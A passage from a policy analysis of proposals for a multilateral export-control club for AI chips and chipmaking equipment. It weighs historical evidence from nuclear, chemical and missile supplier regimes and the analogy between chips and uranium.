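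Wolf and Weinstein propose a regime for a core group of "techno-democracies". It would address weapons-related controls that Russia blocks elsewhere and issues that the existing groups don't cover, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and the use of surveillance equipment to abuse human rights. Members would need laws that let them control unlisted goods and single out particular countries. In return, they would trade more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports. The proposal explicitly leaves open which countries should be founders.

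CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* recommends a coalition broader than Wassenaar, because Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have important chip industries but aren't Wassenaar members. The coalition's members would agree on common lists, notify one another of exports in advance and work together to check end users.

Rogowsky discusses a "Tech Control Alliance" that would grow out of G7 cooperation, with common lists, shared licensing data and near-real-time updates. He considers it an open question whether governments would trust one another enough to give up the bit of sovereignty it would require.

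The STRIDE Act, the House bill that would have the State Department align controls with allies, covers chipmaking equipment, design software, materials and skilled staff, as well as chemicals and gases that current American rules largely miss. A Just Security article describes it as the basis for a "CoCom 2.0" that would begin with chipmaking equipment.

| Proposal | Members | Scope |
|---|---|---|
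| Wolf and Weinstein | Unnamed core group of democracies | Strategic technology, human rights, and weapons-related items that Russia blocks |
| CSIS | Wider than Wassenaar, with Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | Advanced chips for China |
| Rogowsky | G7, then others | Emerging technology |
| STRIDE Act | Allies and partners, none named | The whole chip supply chain |
| Just Security | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Chipmaking equipment first |

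None of these proposals includes a voting rule, although slow decisions are one of their main complaints about the existing groups.

Sceptics whom Casey cites doubt that a new institution would add much to small arrangements like the 2023 one. They also expect trouble over naming China, because Europe's economy is far more closely tied to China's than it was to the Soviet Union's. Lewis adds that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that a US administration which has spent a year criticising NATO is badly placed to ask its members for help with China. This may be the most serious obstacle at present. CoCom's members argued about the control list for 40 years even though they largely agreed on who the enemy was.

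### Pax Silica

One standing forum already exists in Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing the declaration.

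The signatories promise in general terms to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration contains no control list, no licensing rule and no duty to consult before a sale, so it is not an export control agreement. The forum also includes both sellers of AI chips and some of their most eager customers. This is useful for arranging investment, but the customers would have a reason to resist strict controls if the forum ever tried to negotiate them.

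### A voting rule for six members

A small club would reach consensus more easily, but the advantage may be smaller than its supporters expect. Suppose each member has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed control, independently of the others. The chance that all of Wassenaar's 42 members accept is 0.98⁴², or about 43%. For a club of six it is about 89%.

Now suppose one of the six makes the product and has only a 50% chance of accepting. The chance of consensus falls to 0.98⁵ × 0.5, or about 45%, barely above Wassenaar's. Real governments influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but one member with a company to protect can reduce the chance of consensus as much as dozens of extra members with no strong views.

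If five votes out of six were enough, the chance would rise to about 95%. However, the outvoted government would still issue its own licences, so the Netherlands could approve a sale of EUV machines even if the other members had outvoted it. To prevent this, members would have to promise in advance to apply decisions they had voted against, which none of the supplier groups requires.

A workable compromise might be to let five of the six members add a product to the control list, unless the sixth is its only maker, whose consent is necessary in practice anyway. For products that several members make, an outvoted government could be allowed to delay the control for a few months and explain its objection, but not to stop it.

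A club that wanted to deny chips to China could also adopt CoCom's rule that any member could veto an exception. The veto would suit a club based on safeguards less well, because one member could refuse a buyer who had accepted every condition, and buyers would have less reason to accept the conditions.

### Taiwan

Taiwan could not join the Australia Group under the group's present rules, which require members to belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Taiwan can't join that treaty because the United Nations doesn't recognise it as a state. China could veto a Taiwanese application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

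Taiwan nevertheless cooperates, both through its trade agreement with the United States and in other ways. Australia Group officials held talks with Taipei in 2014 and 2016, and Rogowsky counts Taiwan among the 39 members of the coalition that aligned its controls against Russia.

A chip club would have no treaty for Taiwan to sign, so its members wouldn't have to take a position on whether Taiwan is a state. This has precedents. The European Union has a full vote in the Australia Group without being a state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG FAQ* refers to "participating governments" rather than "member states". Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, a category that suits a body concerned with what crosses borders.

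China would object to any of these formulas and might retaliate against the other members. Those members could try to avoid this by making Taiwan an adherent, but Taiwan would then have no vote on rules that affected TSMC more than any other company. A full seat under a neutral name would be worth the dispute with China, because without Taiwan's willing cooperation the club would depend on American pressure to control finished chips.

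### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Netherlands can control chipmaking equipment under its own law, but most dual-use goods move freely within the EU. If only the Dutch required a licence for a machine, a dealer could in principle send it to another member state and export it from there. EU law partly closes this gap by allowing other member states to require licences for the items on a country's national control list once the European Commission has published it. The Commission first published such a list in October 2023.

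According to Rogowsky, Dutch officials were also uneasy about their government being the only one in the EU to act openly against China, and they pressed for a common European approach. In September 2025 the EU added lithography, etching and deposition equipment, along with some advanced chips, to its common control list, so the Dutch are no longer alone in licensing them.

The club would have to decide whether to give a seat to the European Commission, which has a vote in the Australia Group but is only an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Observer status would suit a chip club better, because the Commission could prepare changes to the EU list while the club was still discussing them, and the club wouldn't have to wait for 27 governments to agree on a common position. Germany and the Netherlands would keep their own votes. Germany may want a larger club, since it prefers controls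 with wide participation, including countries such as India, so that they don't look like a Western bloc's rules.

### Buyers that want a seat

Large buyers have a fair claim to be heard, because the club's rules would determine what they could build. The NSG has never completely separated suppliers from buyers, since most of its members are also major importers of nuclear goods. But members must also be able to supply or tranship such goods, and a Gulf state that only buys chips would not qualify under a similar rule.

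India is harder to classify. It is a large market that aims to make chips, and the United States wants its help in keeping sensitive technology from rivals. Rogowsky reports that India resists anything like a Western club that could restrict its development. It abstained on all three of China's UN resolutions even though it belongs to the Australia Group.

Some transit countries have already accepted obligations without getting a vote. In trade agreements of October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised the United States that they would align with its export controls and make sure their companies don't replace the sales American firms give up. A club could ask the same of its adherents and offer them easier access to chips in return.

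In a club based on safeguards, buyers could help run the inspectorate instead of voting on control lists. This would give them a say in how inspectors treated their data centres without letting them block controls on products they wanted to buy.

### China

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has admitted countries it once tried to restrict. It grew from seven fairly like-minded members to 29 in its first decade, and a study that Casey quotes lists Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa among its former targets. China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is less encouraging, because it built reactors for Pakistan and has refused to admit India.

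China could not sensibly join a club whose purpose was to deny it chips. Its cooperation would be valuable to a club based on safeguards, though, because Huawei could no longer win customers by offering chips without inspections. Adherence without membership would be the safer first step, because China would apply the agreed conditions to its own exports and the club could watch how it did so before giving it any power over the rules.

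The founders should also write a suspension rule before they admit anyone whose cooperation they doubt. Under a rule of consensus minus one, the other members could suspend a government that broke its commitments without needing its consent. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe used this rule to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. The rule would fail if the offender had even one ally in the club, but it is still better than the Wassenaar Arrangement's full consensus rule, which lets Russia block action against itself.

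China might refuse to follow rules it didn't help write, since its UN resolutions are largely a complaint about groups that choose their own members. The club could negotiate the safeguards with China in a separate forum, while the six suppliers still decided among themselves who could buy chipmaking equipment.

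## Evidence on whether supplier groups slowed the spread of weapons

Choosing members and voting rules carefully matters only if a supplier group keeps weapons away from some buyers or at least delays them. It is hard to establish whether the three existing groups have done this, because a government that considers building a bomb and drops the idea when it can't buy the machines may leave no programme for historians to count. Suppose ten governments want a weapon, six give up early for this reason, and two of the other four succeed. In a study of known programmes, the success rate would be 50% despite the controls, although only two of the ten governments got the weapon.

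The groups may also look more effective than they are because governments founded the NSG and the Australia Group after serious failures. Calmer years often follow an unusually bad one, and later improvements may also have had other causes, such as the NPT or the end of the Cold War. The groups' own records are of little help, since GAO found that many members had never reported refusing an export.

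Comparing the goods a group controlled with those it left out is more informative, because buyers often wanted both in the same years.

### Pakistan and the uncontrolled parts

The NSG's 1978 guidelines left out the ordinary industrial parts that a buyer could use to build a nuclear plant. Members had discussed these "grey area" goods in the 1970s without reaching agreement, and the full group then did not meet again until March 1991. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) uses British government archives to reconstruct why the meetings stopped. France refused to make inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply, and it worried that developing countries would think the suppliers were uniting against them. The Carter administration had meanwhile moved its campaign against plutonium reprocessing to another forum.

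Pakistan had two routes to a bomb in the mid-1970s. The first was a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. France had agreed to sell Pakistan one but called off the sale after the United States objected. The second was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for a bomb from a slightly heavier kind. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco and returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme. By 1977 he was buying parts from Urenco's own suppliers.

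Many of these parts needed no export licence. Centrifuge motors, for example, run on high-frequency electricity from a device called an inverter, and lifts and factory machines use less specialised inverters. British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for enrichment, but they didn't decide to control exports of them until October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by that year. One trade official accepted the decision reluctantly, fearing it would harm ordinary business. Britain had no group to call together, so it approached the five other countries it thought made suitable inverters and six more that might. It left out the Soviet Union, South Korea, Brazil and several others that could have made them.

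The gap in the guidelines surely helped Pakistan, but an active group might not have closed it in time. When NSG experts drew up a dual-use list in 1991, they needed only four meetings over nine months. However, Carlton Thorne, who chaired their working group, gave the Gulf War much of the credit for the early agreement. In 1976 industrial parts had not yet caused a comparable shock, and governments had commercial reasons to wait.

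Iraq exploited the same gap in the 1980s. Its case is little help in estimating how long controls can delay a determined buyer, because war and United Nations inspectors ended its programme in 1991.

### Rabta and Khan's customers

Unlike the relevant group in Pakistan's case, the Australia Group was meeting regularly when Libya built its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The main contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, a company from West Germany, which had belonged to the group from the start. But by Brockmann's account the group did not yet cover manufacturing equipment, so Libya could buy much of a chemical factory from companies in member countries while their governments controlled some of the chemicals it would use.

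The effect of the stricter controls that followed is hard to isolate because a treaty banning chemical weapons, with its own inspectors, took effect in 1997.

Khan's network caused a different kind of failure. It began by buying centrifuge parts for Pakistan and later sold the technology to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge work secret, but the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, notes that this did not stop Khan's theft.

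The network got some of its parts from outside the NSG. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components for Libya, and traders in Dubai forwarded them. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. In October 2003 American and Italian officials seized thousands of these components from a ship on its way to Libya.

Libya gave up its programme two months later without having built a working enrichment plant. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that political and bureaucratic institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. Kemp thinks export controls make such weaknesses worse. This is plausible, since an organisation that can't run a research programme will also struggle to replace a part it can't import. Iran and North Korea got much further with technology from the same source.

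### Counting new nuclear powers

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, tried to measure the effect of cooperation among suppliers across the whole nuclear age. She used twenty archives and dozens of interviews to identify who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enrichment or reprocessing. She argues that buyers play competing sellers off against one another to get better technology on looser terms. In her account, great powers can stop this by organising the sellers into a cartel, which is easier when those powers are not bitter rivals and easiest when there is only one great power.

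| Period | Conditions | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense US–Soviet rivalry, no effective cartel | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Milder rivalry, NSG founded | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | American dominance, NSG strengthened | 1 | 0.4 |

South Africa also gave up its weapons in the last period. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few that went ahead came with strict inspections.

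The pattern fits the theory, but there are only ten cases. Even if states had acquired weapons at a constant rate over the 70 years, there would be about an 8% chance that seven or more of the ten did so in the first 30.

Two of Gheorghe's case studies show how the mechanism might work. In the 1950s India let Britain, France, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union compete for its business. France offered a reactor that the French atomic energy commission would build and oversee over five years. Britain then supplied a better design and left India more control over it. India also refused international inspections of the facilities it imported. An American company helped design the reprocessing plant that later produced India's plutonium.

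South Korea tried something similar in the 1970s with a French reprocessing plant and Canadian reactors. American analysts expected it to be able to build a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had sold South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

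The NSG also adopted its guidelines in January 1976, according to Gheorghe, so the decisive pressure on South Korea came before the group had common rules. Much of that pressure involved American money and trade. The talks among suppliers may well have made it easier to persuade France and Canada, but South Korea was unusually easy to pressure because it was an ally that depended on the United States for its defence.

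Early (2020), reviewing the study in *Article Review 136*, finds that the growing strength of the whole non-proliferation system explains the decline more simply. The NPT, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the worldwide duty to control exports all came into force during the same decades. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technology was unsafe to share, regardless of the balance of power. Early suggests waiting for a better test of the theory. As several great powers compete again, sales of sensitive plants should rise sharply over 10 to 20 years if the theory is right, but not if suppliers have simply learned from India's test.

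Gheorghe calls the NSG highly effective from 1975, while Stewart considers it incomplete until the 1990s. Most of the disagreement comes from what each of them studied. Gheorghe's figures cover sales of entire facilities and leave out trade in components, which was what Pakistan was buying. The publisher's description of her later book, *Market of Doom*, likewise lists Iraq among the latecomers that ran into supplier discipline, although Iraq bought industrial equipment on a large scale. A government could find it nearly impossible to buy an enrichment plant and still buy most of what it needed to build one.

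### Whether buyers needed foreign help

How much this matters depends on how hard it is to build a plant from parts. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) covers the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes, based on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and on declassified American and British government studies. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp concludes that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

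Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, and David Albright, a nuclear analyst, had taken nearly the opposite view at an event hosted by Carnegie (2010), where they described programmes as rarely home-grown, with other governments, companies and smugglers all contributing. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) used a new dataset on sensitive nuclear transfers to examine why states make them.

Both views can be right, because a government in a hurry will take foreign help even if it could manage without it. Pakistan's engineers might eventually have designed a centrifuge themselves, but they had Urenco's drawings to work from. Kemp's evidence also concerns only one technology. He still sees a use for controls on more advanced centrifuges and on other ways of making bomb material, such as plutonium production, which requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

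Kemp's sample is limited too, because it includes only countries that started centrifuge programmes and leaves out any that considered it and decided against it. Those might well have been the countries with the weakest industries.

Researchers also disagree about whether peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely. In his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued that it does. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disputes this. The question matters for any group that offers supply under safeguards, because the offer can backfire if the civilian trade itself teaches a country how to build the weapon.

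Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, combined 14 existing datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. She found that outsiders get countries to give up nuclear programmes more by reducing their desire for weapons than by reducing their ability to make them. A policy's effect on the target's sense of security mattered most. The most common forms of coercion were more likely to encourage a programme than to end one. These statistics can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments use coercion mostly in the hardest cases. But they suggest that refusing to sell a technology can increase demand for it.

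### Condor II and other missiles

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on the Condor II ballistic missile, using technology from Western Europe. The governments of the main supplying countries helped found the MTCR in 1987, and the joint project ended in 1990. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, counts the project's end among the successes of diplomacy based on MTCR standards. He also lists the end of programmes in Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa, and Libya's agreement in 2003 to give up its larger missiles.

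Spector acknowledges that events outside the MTCR helped in nearly all of these cases. Argentina, for instance, had a new president who wanted better relations with Washington, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Spector claims that agreed standards let diplomats use such opportunities. This is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody knows how many of the programmes would have ended anyway.

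One item on Spector's list is doubtful. He credits the MTCR with China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, an assessment of the MTCR's first 25 years, records that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993.

Karp's figures are otherwise encouraging. In the late 1980s, roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental-range missiles. By 2012 there were at most four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and perhaps Pakistan. The MTCR had less success with the missiles it neglected. Its negotiators gave up on stopping the spread of the Soviet Scud, which about a dozen countries already had, and more countries then acquired it. The number of states investing in cruise missiles also grew. The rules covered cruise missiles, but governments applied the rules less firmly as the technology became simpler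 and leading members used such missiles in their own wars.

The comparison supports the idea that controls had some effect, because the end of the Cold War should have reduced demand for Scuds and cruise missiles too. But it isn't a clean test, since the negotiators left out the Scud because it was already widespread, and it was therefore likely to keep spreading whatever they did.

Most countries that gave up missiles did not do so for lack of technology. Several continued to build space rockets, which need much the same skills. They often received something in exchange. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 after winning American help for its space programme, and South Korea joined in 2001 after assurances that it could build larger space rockets and missiles within the MTCR's limits. In these cases the controls were useful mainly because members could offer to relax them.

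Later verdicts vary with the standard each analyst applies. Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and concluded that the MTCR had slowed their spread. In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry (2003) argues that such arrangements may weaken a state's determination for a while but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff which found that the MTCR had not achieved its core purpose. Karp attributes the disagreement to a change in what analysts asked. They first asked how many programmes the MTCR could stop, but after it succeeded with the easier countries, they asked whether it could stop the hardest ones, Iran and North Korea.

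### Delay, cost and the buyer's own industry

The evidence suggests that supplier groups delayed determined buyers far more often than they stopped them. Karp cites the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, who thinks that export controls can no longer halt Iran's missile industry and that imports now only speed it up. Yet according to American diplomatic cables, Iran was still getting Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, as late as 2010. Iran apparently found some small parts easier to import than to make, even with a fairly capable missile industry.

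The effect on cost is less clear. Gheorghe argues that competing sellers cut their prices, which leaves the buyer more money for its military programme. This implies that a cartel makes the whole programme more expensive. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, an article about sales by Russia, China and North Korea, accepts that controls can make a programme more expensive or politically damaging even when they barely affect such suppliers. But a higher price may not deter a government. Kemp's article, as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), estimates that a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Even if controls had tripled that price, most governments could still have paid it.

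The same passage describes how enriching uranium came to require far fewer resources. The American plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. It employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians with centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a room the size of a school cafeteria.

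A basic centrifuge design from the 1960s remained good enough for a country that wanted a first bomb, while the country's machine tools, its engineers and the published literature got better every decade. Kemp considers this the main reason controls stopped working. Karp observes the same thing in rocketry, where better electronics and manufacturing have made long-range missiles simpler and cheaper to build. In both fields, the controls gave governments limited time to change the buyer's mind.

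### A product that is replaced every year or two

Kemp's argument depends on the buyer wanting a fixed capability, but some buyers of AI chips want to keep up with the best chips, which keep improving. If controls delay a country's bomb by three years, it still ends up with the same weapon. If they keep it three years behind on chips, whose processing performance has lately grown by about two-thirds a year, its chips will be roughly a fifth as powerful as the best ones for as long as the gap lasts. Delay is therefore more useful to a club whose members want to keep a lead, provided that Chinese domestic production doesn't shorten the delay.

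A chip suppliers club that wants to keep everyone from a particular dangerous AI capability has a harder task than the nuclear suppliers, because more efficient algorithms make that capability easier to reach each year, even with old chips. The centrifuge Kemp describes stayed equally hard to build while the buyers' industries improved.

Centrifuge designs also keep their value for longer than AI chips after a leak. Khan's stolen drawings were still useful to new buyers almost thirty years later, because centrifuges built to an old design can still make bomb material. A smuggled AI chip loses much of its value within a few years. Stolen designs for a lithography machine would be closer to the centrifuge case, since a country that built a copy could make its own chips for years. The Khan network is therefore a stronger argument for protecting the know-how behind chipmaking equipment than for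 tracking every processor.

Slow decisions would also harm a chip club more, because a delay as long as Britain's two years of hesitation over inverters would last at least one full generation of processors.

The deals with Brazil and South Korea may be the part of the missile record that applies best to AI chips. Members offered continuing access to technology in return for restraint. A similar bargain would suit buyers who regularly need new chips, but a club that simply refuses to sell has nothing comparable to offer them.

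## The case for the analogy, premise by premise

The record of the weapons groups is a guide to AI chips only if the two trades are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are alike has five premises:

1. A few states control the supply, so they can decide who gets the goods.
2. AI chips matter to advanced AI as much as fissile material matters to a bomb.
3. The supplying states want controls for the same purpose.
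4. They can afford to lose the sales and to face retaliation.
5. Countries outside the group will accept the rules, or at least won't undermine them.

A club meant to deny chips to a named country depends on these premises differently from one that supplies any buyer who accepts safeguards.

### Few suppliers, so far

Many steps in making an AI chip have fewer manufacturers than any dual-use item on the NSG's list, by Belfield's count. In September 2024, Belfield thought this was unlikely to change soon because the supply chain had taken decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies had kept high margins despite other companies' attempts to compete.

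The comparison slightly overstates how concentrated chip supply is relative to other controlled goods, because it sets ordinary industrial goods such as machine tools against the narrowest steps in chipmaking. Few companies build whole reactors or enrichment plants, and many make the cables and power supplies in an AI server. But a chipmaker needs every step, so a single step without an alternative supplier can hold up the whole product. By contrast, about a dozen countries might have made the inverters Pakistan needed for its centrifuges.

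A more serious objection is that China has begun to make many of these things itself. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the Chinese-made share of China's equipment market at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% by 2030. The share of installed machines is higher, and Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that it rose from about 25% to 35% in one year. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, gives both measures and explains that the lower one counts spending on new equipment that year. Chinese tools are presumably cheaper on average, which would reduce their share of spending.

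China's progress differs by type of tool. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found steady gains in deposition, etching and cleaning tools and in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Lithography was still among the weakest segments. But in July, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that China had begun manufacturing its own immersion lithography machines, the type at the centre of the 2023 arrangement.

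Chinese companies have also taken much of their home market for AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of that market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34%, with 678,000 chips, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei had 28%, with 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Four other Chinese companies together had 19%.

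Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than in the number of chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips will have the processing performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

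| Step | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition tools | Chinese makers are steadily gaining market share |
| Immersion lithography | Domestic production has reportedly begun |
| EUV lithography | Domestic machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Advanced fabrication | SMIC packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Chinese output is enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips |

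Supply is therefore still concentrated in the steps that limit Chinese AI chips most. Belfield's expectation has held up well for these steps but less well for ordinary tools. A club that tried to control every chipmaking tool would rely on an advantage that shrinks each year, partly because of the controls themselves. According to 이, American restrictions and a worldwide shortage of equipment have sped up the switch to Chinese tools.

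Suppliers that control the supply may still choose to sell. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

### Chips and uranium

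*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium. States that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the paper argues that control of AI chips now offers similar power. Belfield likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to produce and possible to regulate. Both also take place in large facilities that are difficult to hide.

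The similarity is real for the largest models, which companies train on tens of thousands of chips. But physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, and there is no such minimum for the chips needed to train an AI model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs rather than more computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for controlling chips.

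But better algorithms also help the side with more chips. If a new method halves the computation needed for a model, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still train a larger model or run ten times as many copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic power to depend partly on how many chips it has for running AI agents. Chatham House acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Chips can therefore give a country a lasting advantage even if a determined rival can reach any particular ability without the best chips.

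Remote access is a second difference. A government can't build a bomb with uranium that stays in another country, but a company can train a model on chips it rents abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's total, or roughly 2.8 million H100s (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). The two estimates use different methods, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of renting. But ChinaTalk finds that most of China's supply comes from domestic companies and the cloud.

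Renting does give suppliers a control they lack with uranium, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can recall enriched uranium from a foreign store. Chatham House wants governments to verify who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and the US rule of November 2026 already covers some of this use. To use this control, a chip club would have to regulate cloud companies as well as exports, which none of the three weapons groups does.

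In some ways a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that makes the dangerous product, a trained model. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can make as many copies as he likes, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the original. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights as a separate task from tracking chips.

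Another difficulty is that civilian and harmful uses are harder to tell apart for chips than for uranium. Power reactors mostly run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, and an inspector can measure the enrichment. An inspector can't tell from a chip whether its owner will use it for medicine or for cyberattacks. Belfield replies that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could exempt nearly all electronics. That would protect makers of phones and cars, but most uses of the controlled chips would still be civilian.

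James Lewis of CEPA doubts that chips matter so much even for military power. He argues that chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons, and that Russia didn't need advanced ones to invade Ukraine. He is probably right about today's weapons. But advocates of chip controls worry about what much more capable AI could add to an army, a cyberattack or weapons research, and his examples are weaker evidence about that.

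### A shared purpose

The weapons groups help enforce bans that most of the world accepts. The Australia Group links its guidelines to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and almost every country has joined the NPT. A German official who blocks the export of a nerve gas ingredient doesn't have to persuade Japan that nerve gas should be banned. The guidelines don't name any country as an enemy, so members can disagree about China or Russia and still refuse the same sale.

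American chip controls were first meant to hold back a rival, China. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe a common interest in keeping chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely more on deterrence to restrain a great power, with rivals threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. Their comparison of chips with uranium therefore gives only limited support to a club directed against China.

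Almost every government could agree to keep AI weapons from terrorists, but chip controls would contribute relatively little to that goal. A terrorist group with a stolen or freely published model might need only a few servers to run it. A state that wants to train leading models needs a very large supply of chips. Controls therefore work better against states, but potential members disagree more about states than about terrorists.

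Lewis thinks Europe worries more about Russia than about China, and says Washington's apparent accommodation of Russia has made Europeans suspicious of the United States. He does think Europe has an interest in restricting technology for China, because the EU recognises that Chinese export policies could destroy European industries. But European governments can do this without American leadership, and he expects them to resist threats.

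Recent events support this. On 25 November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing and said his government was trying to stop the MATCH Act. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two governments then issued a joint declaration stressing the importance of their consultations on export controls. A club aimed at China would therefore include a government that discusses its export controls with China. Five days later the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said Europe shared the goal of preventing misuse of technology that threatens common security, but that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them.

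Governments can support the same rule for different reasons. The Netherlands and Japan restricted some lithography machines in 2023, though neither named China. But different reasons make it harder for members to agree on what to control next. Just Security proposes restricting equipment for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, because it expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the leading producer of the chips used in cars and refrigerators. A Dutch minister could agree that an EUV machine is a security risk but see a ban on tools for car chips as trade policy.

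The United States also needs a more consistent purpose. Chatham House points out that the Trump administration scrapped a framework for worldwide chip controls in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress pushed for stricter ones. Partners that plan factories years ahead can't easily follow both policies.

### What members would lose

ASML's sales to China, nearly a third of its total in 2025, were worth about €9.52 billion, according to Chen's Global Times article. Other equipment makers have depended on China just as much. In their 2024 financial years, China provided 37% of revenue at Applied Materials, 42% at Lam Research, 43% at KLA and 44% at Tokyo Electron. Chinese factories were buying unusually large amounts of equipment then, so these shares may well have fallen since.

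ASML also earned €8.19 billion, a quarter of its 2025 sales, from servicing and upgrading installed machines worldwide, though only part of this came from China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

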